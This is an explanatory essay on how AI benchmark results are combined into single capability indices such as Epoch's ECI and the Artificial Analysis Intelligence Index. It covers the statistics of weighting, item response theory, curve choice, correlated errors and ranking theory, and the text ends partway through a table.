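# What is lost when AI benchmark results are combined into a single capability index

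## How many benchmark scores become one number

A capability index is a single number that sums up how well an AI model does on many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a related figure called the time horizon. Forecasters, AI companies and governments use these numbers to describe how fast AI is improving, because one line on a chart is much easier to read and extrapolate than forty separate ones.

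Two models can have the same index value and still be good at different things. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave a score of 53 to both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra completed 59.1% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, and Fable completed 52.0%. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase, a set of long business projects, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Artificial Analysis also reported an average cost per task of $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable, which the index does not include. Someone who knew only the index value could not tell which model to choose for command-line work. The way the index is calculated strongly affects whether that person could still make useful forecasts, such as how next year's models will do on the same tests or when a model will be able to do a particular dangerous task.

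A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage of tasks a model gets right. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives the example of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get very high scores on it, although o3 is the stronger model. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate weaker models. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable.

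A benchmark is informative only while models score somewhere in its middle range. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, so a forecaster has no single benchmark that covers a five-year trend. Switching to a new one halfway doesn't work either, because 40% on the new test doesn't represent the same level of capability as 40% on the old one. Many pairs of models also have no benchmark in common. An index is meant to solve both problems.

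### Weighted averages

The simplest way to combine scores is to average them. Artificial Analysis does this in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, current as of late November 2026. The firm runs nine evaluations under common conditions, sorts them into four categories and gives each category a quarter of the weight.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
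| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for multi-week business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated office software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks through a command line | 10% |
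| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete scientific tasks through a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Answer factual questions correctly | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience v1.1, non-hallucination | Avoid giving wrong answers when it does not know | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

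Raschka (2026) lists the category scores of the model Mistral Large 4 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Their average is (40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 = 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The two do not always agree this closely, because Artificial Analysis freezes one component when it adds a model. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total, but its science score would be twice as high and its knowledge work score much lower.

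The weights act as an exchange rate between benchmarks. Ten extra points on FrontierCode add 1.5 points to the total, and so do fifteen extra points on Terminal-Bench. The firm chose this rate rather than finding it by experiment. The choice may well be sensible, but another firm could choose different weights and reverse the order of two models with close totals.

The tests and their weights also change between versions of an index. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that the heaviest component of its index was GDPval-AA v2, a set of tasks from many occupations, at 20%. By late November, GDPval-AA had no weight. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on 1 September and 53 eight days later, because the newer version of the index included harder tests. Anyone who plots these scores over time has to check that they all come from the same version.

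### Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

Some work has no right answer to count. For an essay or a slide deck it is easier to put two attempts side by side and ask which is better, and a rating system can turn many such verdicts into one number per model. The best known is Elo, which chess players use. If model A has rating R and model B has rating S, the formula for A's chance of winning is

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − S)/400)).

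Two models with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 200 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. A computer finds the ratings that best fit the results of many comparisons. Arena, a public website, collects its comparisons from users, who see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for one.

An Elo rating describes only a model's chances of winning against the other models in the pool. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any of the predictions. A high rating also doesn't show that the winning answers were correct, since a voter may prefer the better-written of two wrong ones.

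Ratings can also go into an average. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses AI models as judges and combines a rating for depth of analysis, a rating for presentation and a pass rate on a checklist into one Elo figure. It subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1, so an Elo of 1,500 becomes 0.5 and adds 7.5 points to the Intelligence Index. Combining the three measures loses detail before the averaging begins. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra's combined Briefcase rating was about 90 points above that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's presentation rating was lower than Sol's.

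### Item response theory

A weighted average works only if every model takes every test. Schools faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they had to compare pupils who sat different exams, some harder than others, in different years. Educational testing uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that explain answers by the test-taker's ability and each question's properties. Ability here is a latent trait, meaning an unobserved quantity that statisticians infer from scores.

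The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives each question a single property, its difficulty. Write θ for a pupil's ability and b for a question's difficulty. Then

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if the pupil's ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. A curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score is called a link function. The choice of curve is an assumption, and using a different S-shaped curve would affect the spacing of the results.

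In the two-parameter model each question also has a discrimination, a, which describes how sharply scores rise as ability rises:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b)).

A pupil one unit above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if the question's discrimination is a = 2, but only 62% if a = 0.5. A question with high discrimination separates pupils very well if their ability is close to its difficulty and badly otherwise, while one with low discrimination separates pupils less sharply but over a wider range.

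The data don't include ability or difficulty, so the computer has to estimate both at once. It can do this because the exams overlap. Suppose Ann sits exams 1 and 2, and Ben sits exams 2 and 3. Exam 2 shows how Ann compares with Ben. With that known, Ann's result on exam 1 and Ben's on exam 3 show which of those two exams is harder, although no pupil sat both. Hundreds of test-takers provide many such overlaps, and the computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together.

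In both models, as long as discrimination is positive, the more able test-taker has a better chance on every question. The models therefore can't represent a pupil who is better than another at algebra but worse at essays.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied the two-parameter form to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

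score = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here "score" is the share of points, between 0 and 1, that the equation predicts a model will earn on a benchmark. C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as the ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model with C = D should score 50%. The slope α is the benchmark's discrimination, and σ is the logistic function from above.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, so the model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)), or about 72%. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, and the same formula gives about 59%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points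 on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steady rise in the index can therefore appear as a much faster rise in scores on one benchmark than on another.

For the December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They dropped every model with three or fewer scores because it had too few links to the rest. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. The scores came partly from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and partly from outside sources, which often do not. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty on extreme values. They had roughly 250 unknowns to estimate, with about five scores for each.

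This method still depends on judgement because people choose the benchmarks, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its content count about twice as much, even if no answers changed. Item response theory normally avoids this by working with individual questions. The ECI uses each benchmark's average score instead because question-level results are often unavailable.

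The equation does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Its predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every C and D, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixed the freezing and boiling points of water. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so an ECI of 150 is not "15% more" than an ECI of 130. Epoch AI makes a fairly strong claim about these differences, that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That would make the ECI an interval scale, which is a scale on which one unit means the same amount everywhere.

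The index has grown since the paper. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks, and its page *Claude Opus 4.5* reports 240 models, the highest scoring 173. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI announced a switch to a Bayesian method in a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. The equation is the same, but least squares finds a single best value for each unknown, while a Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values and how probable each is. Epoch now publishes the mean of that distribution as the ECI, with a 90% credible interval that, given the assumptions, has a 90% probability of containing the true value. The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where the curve is steep enough to be informative. The two anchor models have no interval, so every other interval describes a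 model's position relative to them.

These intervals can be wide. In one of its data tables, Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 with an ECI of 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro with 159.4 (155.8 to 167.5). The intervals overlap so much that the 1.2-point gap between the two models is little basis for a forecast.

Even with better intervals, the index still assumes a single ability. Claude Opus 4.5 has an ECI of 152 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 153, so the equation predicts that Gemini will score slightly higher on every benchmark. Gemini leads by 93% to 86% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is a wider margin than one ECI point would suggest. But Claude leads by 77% to 73% on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software. The difference between a model's actual score and the score its index value predicts is called a residual. A four-point lead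 on one coding test could be chance, but the pattern in Claude's residuals looks stable. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than their general ECI implied, and that the shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing.

Epoch restores some of this information by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, and less well elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method forces all these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so forecasters can't use them to tell whether mathematics is improving faster than software over the long run. The general index includes almost no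 cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build the cybersecurity index. Those 34 count only towards that index, so the general ECI still contains almost no direct evidence about hacking skill.

### The time horizon

To calculate its number, METR collects tasks, mostly in software, records how long skilled humans take on each one, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR can fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. That length is the model's time horizon. If the horizon is two hours, METR expects the model to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours without help, or that it gets halfway through every two-hour task. Hours of human work are meaningful on their own, unlike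 ECI points, but the time horizon is based on only one family of tasks, while the ECI draws on 41 benchmarks.

### Correlation, principal components and the general factor

Most arguments about whether one number is enough rely on three statistical ideas. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. It is near 1 if the models that do well at coding are always the ones that do well at mathematics, and near 0 if knowing one score doesn't help in guessing the other. When scores on all tests correlate positively with one another, statisticians call this a positive manifold. R², a figure related to correlation, is the share of the variation in one quantity that can be predicted from another. Ho and colleagues used it to compare the ECI with METR's time horizon. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time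 horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest and got an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62. The ECI's higher R² is decent evidence that pooling scores removes noise.

Each principal component is a weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation left by the components before it. Take two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8, rescaled so that scores on each vary by the same amount. The first principal component is the sum of the two scores, and it captures (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% of the variation. The second is the difference between them, and it captures the other 10%. Keeping only the first component therefore loses all information about how two models with equal sums differ. The same idea applies to larger sets of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI,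 in which the first component resembled the ECI and the second was a pattern of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which Burnham named "Claudiness".

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. The idea comes from research on human intelligence, and Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test. In a factor model, each test score is part general factor and part something specific to that test. If every test has a correlation of 0.9 with the factor, then any two tests correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and 19% of the variation in each test is unrelated to the factor. A general factor is easily confused with a principal component, which is only a weighted sum of the scores and can be computed for any table of them. If all the correlations are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight and looks like general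 ability, even if several separate skills just improved together. Whether AI scores share one factor is an empirical question, and how well an index can predict results on tests that nobody has run depends on the answer.

### What forecasters do with these numbers

The index is most often used to extrapolate trends in AI capability. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Forecasters also bet on the index directly. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, matches one in a forecasting survey by the group AI Digest. At one point, traders gave 29% to a score between 170 and 175 and 21% to one between 165 and 170. The question resolves to whatever Epoch reports at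 the end of the year, even if Epoch has revised its method in the meantime. Epoch did revise it in November, so the traders were forecasting the effects of changes in Epoch's statistical method as well as progress in AI.

Other uses of the ECI depend on how fast scores rise over time. Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Anthropic computes its own version from internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. It introduced this version in its safety evaluations of the model Claude Mythos Preview. Analysts have also used the ECI to measure the gap between models that anyone can download and those that companies keep closed. Ho and colleagues combined it with data on computing power to estimate how fast training methods improve. They found that the computing power needed for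 a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates across three families of models ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

A forecaster can also guess next year's ECI and use the equation to calculate the expected score on a particular benchmark. Ho and colleagues suggest this mainly for benchmarks with few results so far, and say the forecaster should first check that the benchmark does not depend heavily on a skill the index does not capture. If it does, they think it may be better to ignore the index and extrapolate from the benchmark's own scores.

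## What the mathematics of a single scale can and cannot support

Predicting a model's benchmark score from its ECI relies on the equation score = σ(α × (C − D)) and three assumptions behind it: that all benchmarks draw on one ability, that a model's errors on different benchmarks are unrelated once we know its ability, and that the same S-shaped curve describes every benchmark, apart from its position and steepness. Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities, and that they assumed a single number for simplicity. A false assumption can still give good predictions, so it is useful to know which predictions go wrong when an assumption fails.

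### One ability for every benchmark

Take two benchmarks, each with slope α = 1 and difficulty D = 0. Model A scores 88% on benchmark 1 and 50% on benchmark 2. Model B scores 69% on both. Because the benchmarks have the same slope and difficulty, the equation predicts the same score, σ(C), on each. For model A, least squares looks for the C that minimizes

(0.88 − σ(C))² + (0.50 − σ(C))².

The minimum is where σ(C) equals the average of the two scores, 0.69, which gives C = ln(0.69/0.31) ≈ 0.80. Model B's average is also 0.69, so it gets the same index value. The index therefore predicts 69% for both models on both benchmarks, which is exactly right for B but wrong by 19 points on each benchmark for A. If benchmark 1 tested a dangerous skill and a developer had set a warning level at 80%, A would be well above that level and B well below it.

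The exact tie comes from the fitting method. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of what AI companies charge, fits the log-odds of each score, ln(s/(1 − s)), instead of the score itself. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so A's 88% counts for more than it would as a raw score.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | C by least squares | C by average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
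| A | 88% | 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A with its scores swapped | 50% | 88% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B | 69% | 69% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The Bayesian method that Epoch AI now uses would also rank A above B if the two benchmarks were equally noisy, because its formula for random error depends on the log-odds. But none of these methods distinguishes A from a model with the same two scores swapped, even though those two models are good at opposite things.

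On real data, the loss from using a single scale is moderate on average. Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Most of that fit probably comes from telling weak models from strong ones, since the models span several years of rapid progress. Telling apart models of similar strength is harder. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted from their capability values, and several Claude models scored lower.

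In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) prove a limit on how closely a weighted average can correlate with both of the benchmarks it combines. If scores on two benchmarks have correlation ρ, their equally weighted average has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each, and any other positive weights lower the correlation with one of the two. Sha and Zhao applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public table of six benchmarks. Among 188 mostly well-known models, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, had a correlation of −0.64, so no average of the two can have a correlation above 0.42 with both.

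Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation between MATH and MuSR was about +0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87. Larger models tend to do better on both, and the full table contains a much wider mix of sizes. A single number can therefore work well for comparing a small model with a large one, or this year's models with those of three years ago, but badly for choosing among this year's leaders. Forecasts of specific risks often involve predicting which of several similar models will cross a threshold first, so they need the harder comparison among leaders.

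Benchmarks can rank models differently even when their scores share a very strong common dimension. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that a single principal component explained 95% of the variation in a table of cybersecurity scores. Yet when two benchmarks that both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities ranked the same ten models, some models moved by five places between the rankings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, was 0.29. The two benchmarks had incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers, so at least part of the disagreement may not reflect skill.

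### Errors that do not cancel

The second assumption, local independence, says that once we know a model's ability and a benchmark's properties, the model's result on one benchmark gives no further clue to its result on another. Pooling many benchmarks improves precision because independent errors tend to cancel. If each of n scores has an error with variance v, the error of their average has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is instead

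v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

With ten benchmarks and r = 0.3, this comes to 0.37v, compared with 0.10v for independent errors. The ten benchmarks give about as much precision as 2.7 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the variance cannot fall below 0.3v. Uncertainty intervals for an index will be too narrow if they are calculated as though the errors were independent.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems break this assumption systematically. The wording of a question, the preceding instructions and the model's text-generation settings all shift scores in a consistent direction. An evaluator who runs twenty benchmarks with the same badly chosen settings therefore repeats the same error in all twenty. Specialised skills have a similar effect. A model that is unusually good at software for its general ability will beat its predicted score on most coding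 benchmarks, and the equation will count each result as separate evidence.

The benchmark-splitting problem that Ho and colleagues describe is the extreme case. Suppose someone splits benchmark 1 from the example above into two similar halves. Model A now scores 88%, 88% and 50%, averaging 75.3%, and its C rises from 0.80 to 1.12, while Model B's stays at 0.80. Splitting benchmark 2 instead lowers A's average to 62.7% and its C to 0.52. A therefore moves from a tie with B to a clear lead after the first split or a clear deficit after the second, although neither model has answered any new questions.

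The same thing happens unintentionally when developers build new benchmarks that closely resemble old ones, as they often do. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of 0.96 between BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. An average of the leaderboard's six benchmarks therefore counts much the same information twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the new ranking agreed with the old one at τ = 0.946, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth place, and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places. Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for the six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of the draws, or 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, one of the six benchmarks.

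*MTEB-BR* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for a suite of 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese, which test systems that turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. Dropping the redundant tasks produced a ranking that agreed with the original at τ = 0.97, and seven of the top ten systems stayed in the top ten. A latent-ability fit of the kind the ECI uses agreed with the plain average at τ = 0.91. In both studies, though, the broad order held and the top ranks were less stable, so a forecaster can rely on such an index for a model's general level but should put little weight on which model is first.

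### One curve for every benchmark

The distances between models depend on the curve used to convert percentage scores into capability. On the logistic curve with α = 1, scores of 50% and 69% are 0.80 units apart, 69% and 88% are 1.19 units apart, and 88% and 99% are 2.60 units apart, so the last step counts as more than three times as much progress as the first. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with flat ends, on which scores rise linearly with capability between 0% and 100%. On that line the first two steps are equal, and the last is little more than half the size of either.

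The benchmark data do not show whether the logistic curve or the clipped line is right. The logistic curve had an R² of 0.864 and the clipped line 0.868, and the two did about equally well when Ho and colleagues tested them on held-out data. There is also little reason to expect one shape to suit every benchmark. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing earns about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A benchmark with only easy and very hard tasks would have a plateau in the middle of its curve. If the shapes differ but the index uses the same one for every benchmark, it may rank the models correctly but get the gaps between them wrong.

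The values on a scale are identifiable if the data allow only one set of them. The data allow any zero and unit for the ECI, but this is harmless because changing them doesn't affect ratios of differences between scores, as long as the underlying fit is the same. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 instead of 150. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has 1.60 and o1-mini has 2.16, so o1-mini is (2.16 − 1.60) / (2.65 − 1.60) = 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, whichever zero and unit are used.

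A change of curve can. Give every model a new value K = e^C. The equation becomes

score = K^α / (K^α + e^(αD)),

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. GPT-4 now has 4.95, o1-mini 8.67 and GPT-5 14.15, so o1-mini is only 40% of the way. No benchmark result could favour 53% over 40%, because both versions make identical predictions. The same trick works with any formula that keeps the models in order, as long as we adjust the curves to match. Without the assumption of a logistic curve, the data identify only the order of the models.

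### Whether capability has a unit

Anyone who reads the slope of an ECI chart assumes that equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal gains in capability. Sceptics argue that no available measure has such an axis. Forecasters care about what a model can do in the world, and a benchmark score indicates this only if it reflects a general tendency to do well on tests of that kind, and if that tendency reflects what the model can do in the world. We can say that one model is better than another if these quantities usually rise together, but we can say that one improvement was twice as large as another only if both relationships are almost exact. A student of French who goes from 60% to 80% on a vocabulary test has surely improved, but it would be strange to claim that she improved exactly as much as a beginner who went from 20% to 40%.

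Developers build new benchmarks to separate current models, so the benchmarks change as the models do. A steady rise in the index could therefore come from steady progress, or from slowing progress combined with new benchmarks that are more sensitive to small differences. The equation's slopes and difficulties can distinguish the two cases, but only if every benchmark follows the same form of curve.

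Educational testing offers two solutions, each with a drawback. The first is the Rasch model from the previous section, which requires every question to have the same slope. One extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every question. The unit therefore has the same meaning on every question, although it measures the odds of answering test questions rather than, say, skill as an engineer. AI benchmarks don't have equal slopes. With the slopes that Epoch AI publishes, a gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Which benchmark is harder also depends on the model's ability. A model with an ECI of 150 should score higher on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, but one with an ECI of 140 should score only 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. Building a true Rasch scale would require discarding or redesigning most existing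 benchmarks.

The alternative is Mokken scaling, which Jo and Wilson list among the models that drop assumptions about the curve. It requires only that scores never fall as ability rises. Nearly all benchmarks could qualify, but the resulting scale gives only the order of the models, not the distances between them. The ECI falls between Rasch and Mokken scaling. It assumes the shape of the curve, as Rasch does, but allows each benchmark its own slope, so the change in odds that corresponds to one unit of ECI depends on the benchmark. Jo and Wilson point out that, as a further result, two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail on questions with different discrimination. In a Rasch model, two test-takers with the same number of correct answers on the same questions always get the same estimate.

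Epoch AI agrees that the slope of a trend means nothing by itself, and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. But it maintains that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

There is some evidence that trends are useful. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random group of benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The overall pace therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But every refit used the logistic curve, so they couldn't test that choice of curve. If ECI rises in a straight line, the relabelled value K curves upwards, although both fit the scores equally well. A claim that progress sped up, such as the disputed claim about 2024, therefore depends on the choice of scale as well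 as on the scores.

Zhu tests distances more directly, on a separate capability scale fitted to 4,605 scores. Ten benchmarks link the older and newer models on that scale, and six of them showed signs of working differently for models from different years, perhaps because the questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of 496 models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Zhu then used both versions of the scale to estimate the fall in AI prices at constant capability between January 2025 and July 2026. With all ten benchmarks and the best single estimate of each model's capability, prices fell by about 59% a year. Without the six, they fell by about 32%. Removing the six had halved the extra price associated with each unit of capability, which means small changes in spacing had large effects on a calculation that uses distances.

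Zhu's main method, which handles uncertainty in the capability values differently, gave a smaller change that could be due to chance. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about the same amount in both versions, 1.48 and 1.55 standard deviations. This evidence therefore weakens precise claims about gaps between models more than claims about broad trends.

The sceptics seem right that an ECI point is a unit of capability only relative to the chosen benchmarks and curve. Trend forecasts can still be useful, because a forecaster needs a scale on which past progress followed a regular pattern, and that scale need not have a natural unit. If the forecaster uses the same equation to convert the extrapolated value back into a benchmark score, much of the scale's arbitrariness cancels out. The resulting prediction can turn out wrong, unlike a vague forecast that "progress will be as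 impressive as last year".

### A straight line and an exponential curve

Charts of the ECI over time show roughly straight lines, while charts of METR's time horizon show a curve that shoots upwards. They can describe the same progress. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion between the two, with C on the paper's original scale and the horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), with R² = 0.85.

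The following table starts with GPT-4's value of 1.60 and adds 0.55 units a year, the average rate that Ho and colleagues found for leading models.

| Year | C | Gain in C | Time horizon | Gain in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | | 3.8 minutes | |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 27.6 hours | 24 hours |

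Each addition of 0.55 to C multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6, so progress looks steady in the third column and explosive in the last. As with K = e^C above, this happens because the time horizon is an exponential relabelling of C, though with different constants. METR's own method also suggests this relationship, because it fits a logistic curve with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D.

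The conversion agrees with Epoch AI's rule of thumb that, when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. By the formula, a doubling takes ln(2)/3.69 = 0.19 units. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI and 0.68 or 0.84 units above it on the paper's scale, depending on which of Sonnet's two releases we use. One doubling is therefore between 4.5 and 5.5 ECI points.

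Which chart to use depends on the forecast. The horizon is in the right unit for predicting how long a software task a company could hand over to a model, while C is more convenient for predicting how next year's models will score on a set of benchmarks. Neither chart shows whether capability itself grows linearly or exponentially.

The conversion also has considerable error. An R² of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variation in log horizons unexplained. If log horizons had a standard deviation of 2, a typical error would be √0.15 × 2 = 0.77, or a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. Ho and colleagues had only about 26 models with both numbers, so they tested the formula on roughly ten. Extrapolation makes the uncertainty much larger. They extended the trend by three years, to October 2028, and got a horizon of 17 weeks with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval for the yearly rate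 is 0.45 to 0.67, so after three years its two ends are 0.66 units apart, which corresponds to a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.66), or about 11, in the horizon.

### Uneven measurement error

Some models have much better estimates than others. To see why, divide the noise in a score by the steepness of the curve at that point. In the formula that Epoch AI uses, a benchmark with noise w has a standard deviation of 2w√(p(1 − p)) when the expected score is p, and the curve's steepness there is αp(1 − p). One score therefore determines a model's ECI with a standard error of roughly

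2w / (α√(p(1 − p))).

If w is 0.1, a score of 50% gives a standard error of about 1.9 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. At a score of 95%, the standard errors rise to 4.4 and 11.5. A model that has nearly saturated its benchmarks should therefore be hard to place precisely on the scale.

Zhu therefore expected the best models to have the least certain values, but found the opposite. The median standard error was 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 for the strongest fifth, because evaluators run far more benchmarks on leading models. Across all 782 models, the errors ranged from 0.033 to 3.337. The ECI's intervals also vary, but less. In Epoch AI's data on leading reasoning models, the 90% interval is 5.1 points wide for o1-mini and 2.8 points wide for o1. The difficulty of new benchmarks is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it, because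 few models have scored well on these benchmarks yet and most results are on the flat lower part of the curve.

These differences affect trend lines because a chart of the best score to date shows the highest estimates, which tend to come from models whose errors happened to be positive. A badly measured model is more likely to have a large positive error, and one such model can set an apparent record that disappears when later results lower its estimate.

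Some noise would remain even with unlimited testing. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) considers tasks with several legitimate answers, such as summarising an article, where a grader compares each output with one reference. The paper proves that if the references vary between two independent test runs, the correlation between models' scores in the two runs is always below 1. When an average combines these tasks with tasks that have one right answer, a clear ranking on the single-answer tasks can hide a noisy ranking on the others. Epoch's separate noise setting for each benchmark reduces the influence of the noisy ones, but a reader of the final number still can't tell which skills it measures well.

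### Ranks instead of distances

If distances are hard to justify, an index could use only ranks. Its makers would rank the models from best to worst on each benchmark and then combine the rankings. Elections do the same with voters' preferences, and social choice theory, the theory of elections, shows that this approach also has problems.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. They adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. Suppose that an index uses only ranks and must produce a consistent order whatever the rankings on at least three tasks. It can't also meet all of these conditions:

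- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- No single task decides every comparison.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, and never on which other models are in the table.

Most rank-based indices do not satisfy the last condition. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with nine tasks and an index that counts how often each model beats another.

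| | Order of three models | Order after adding model 4 |
|---|---|---|
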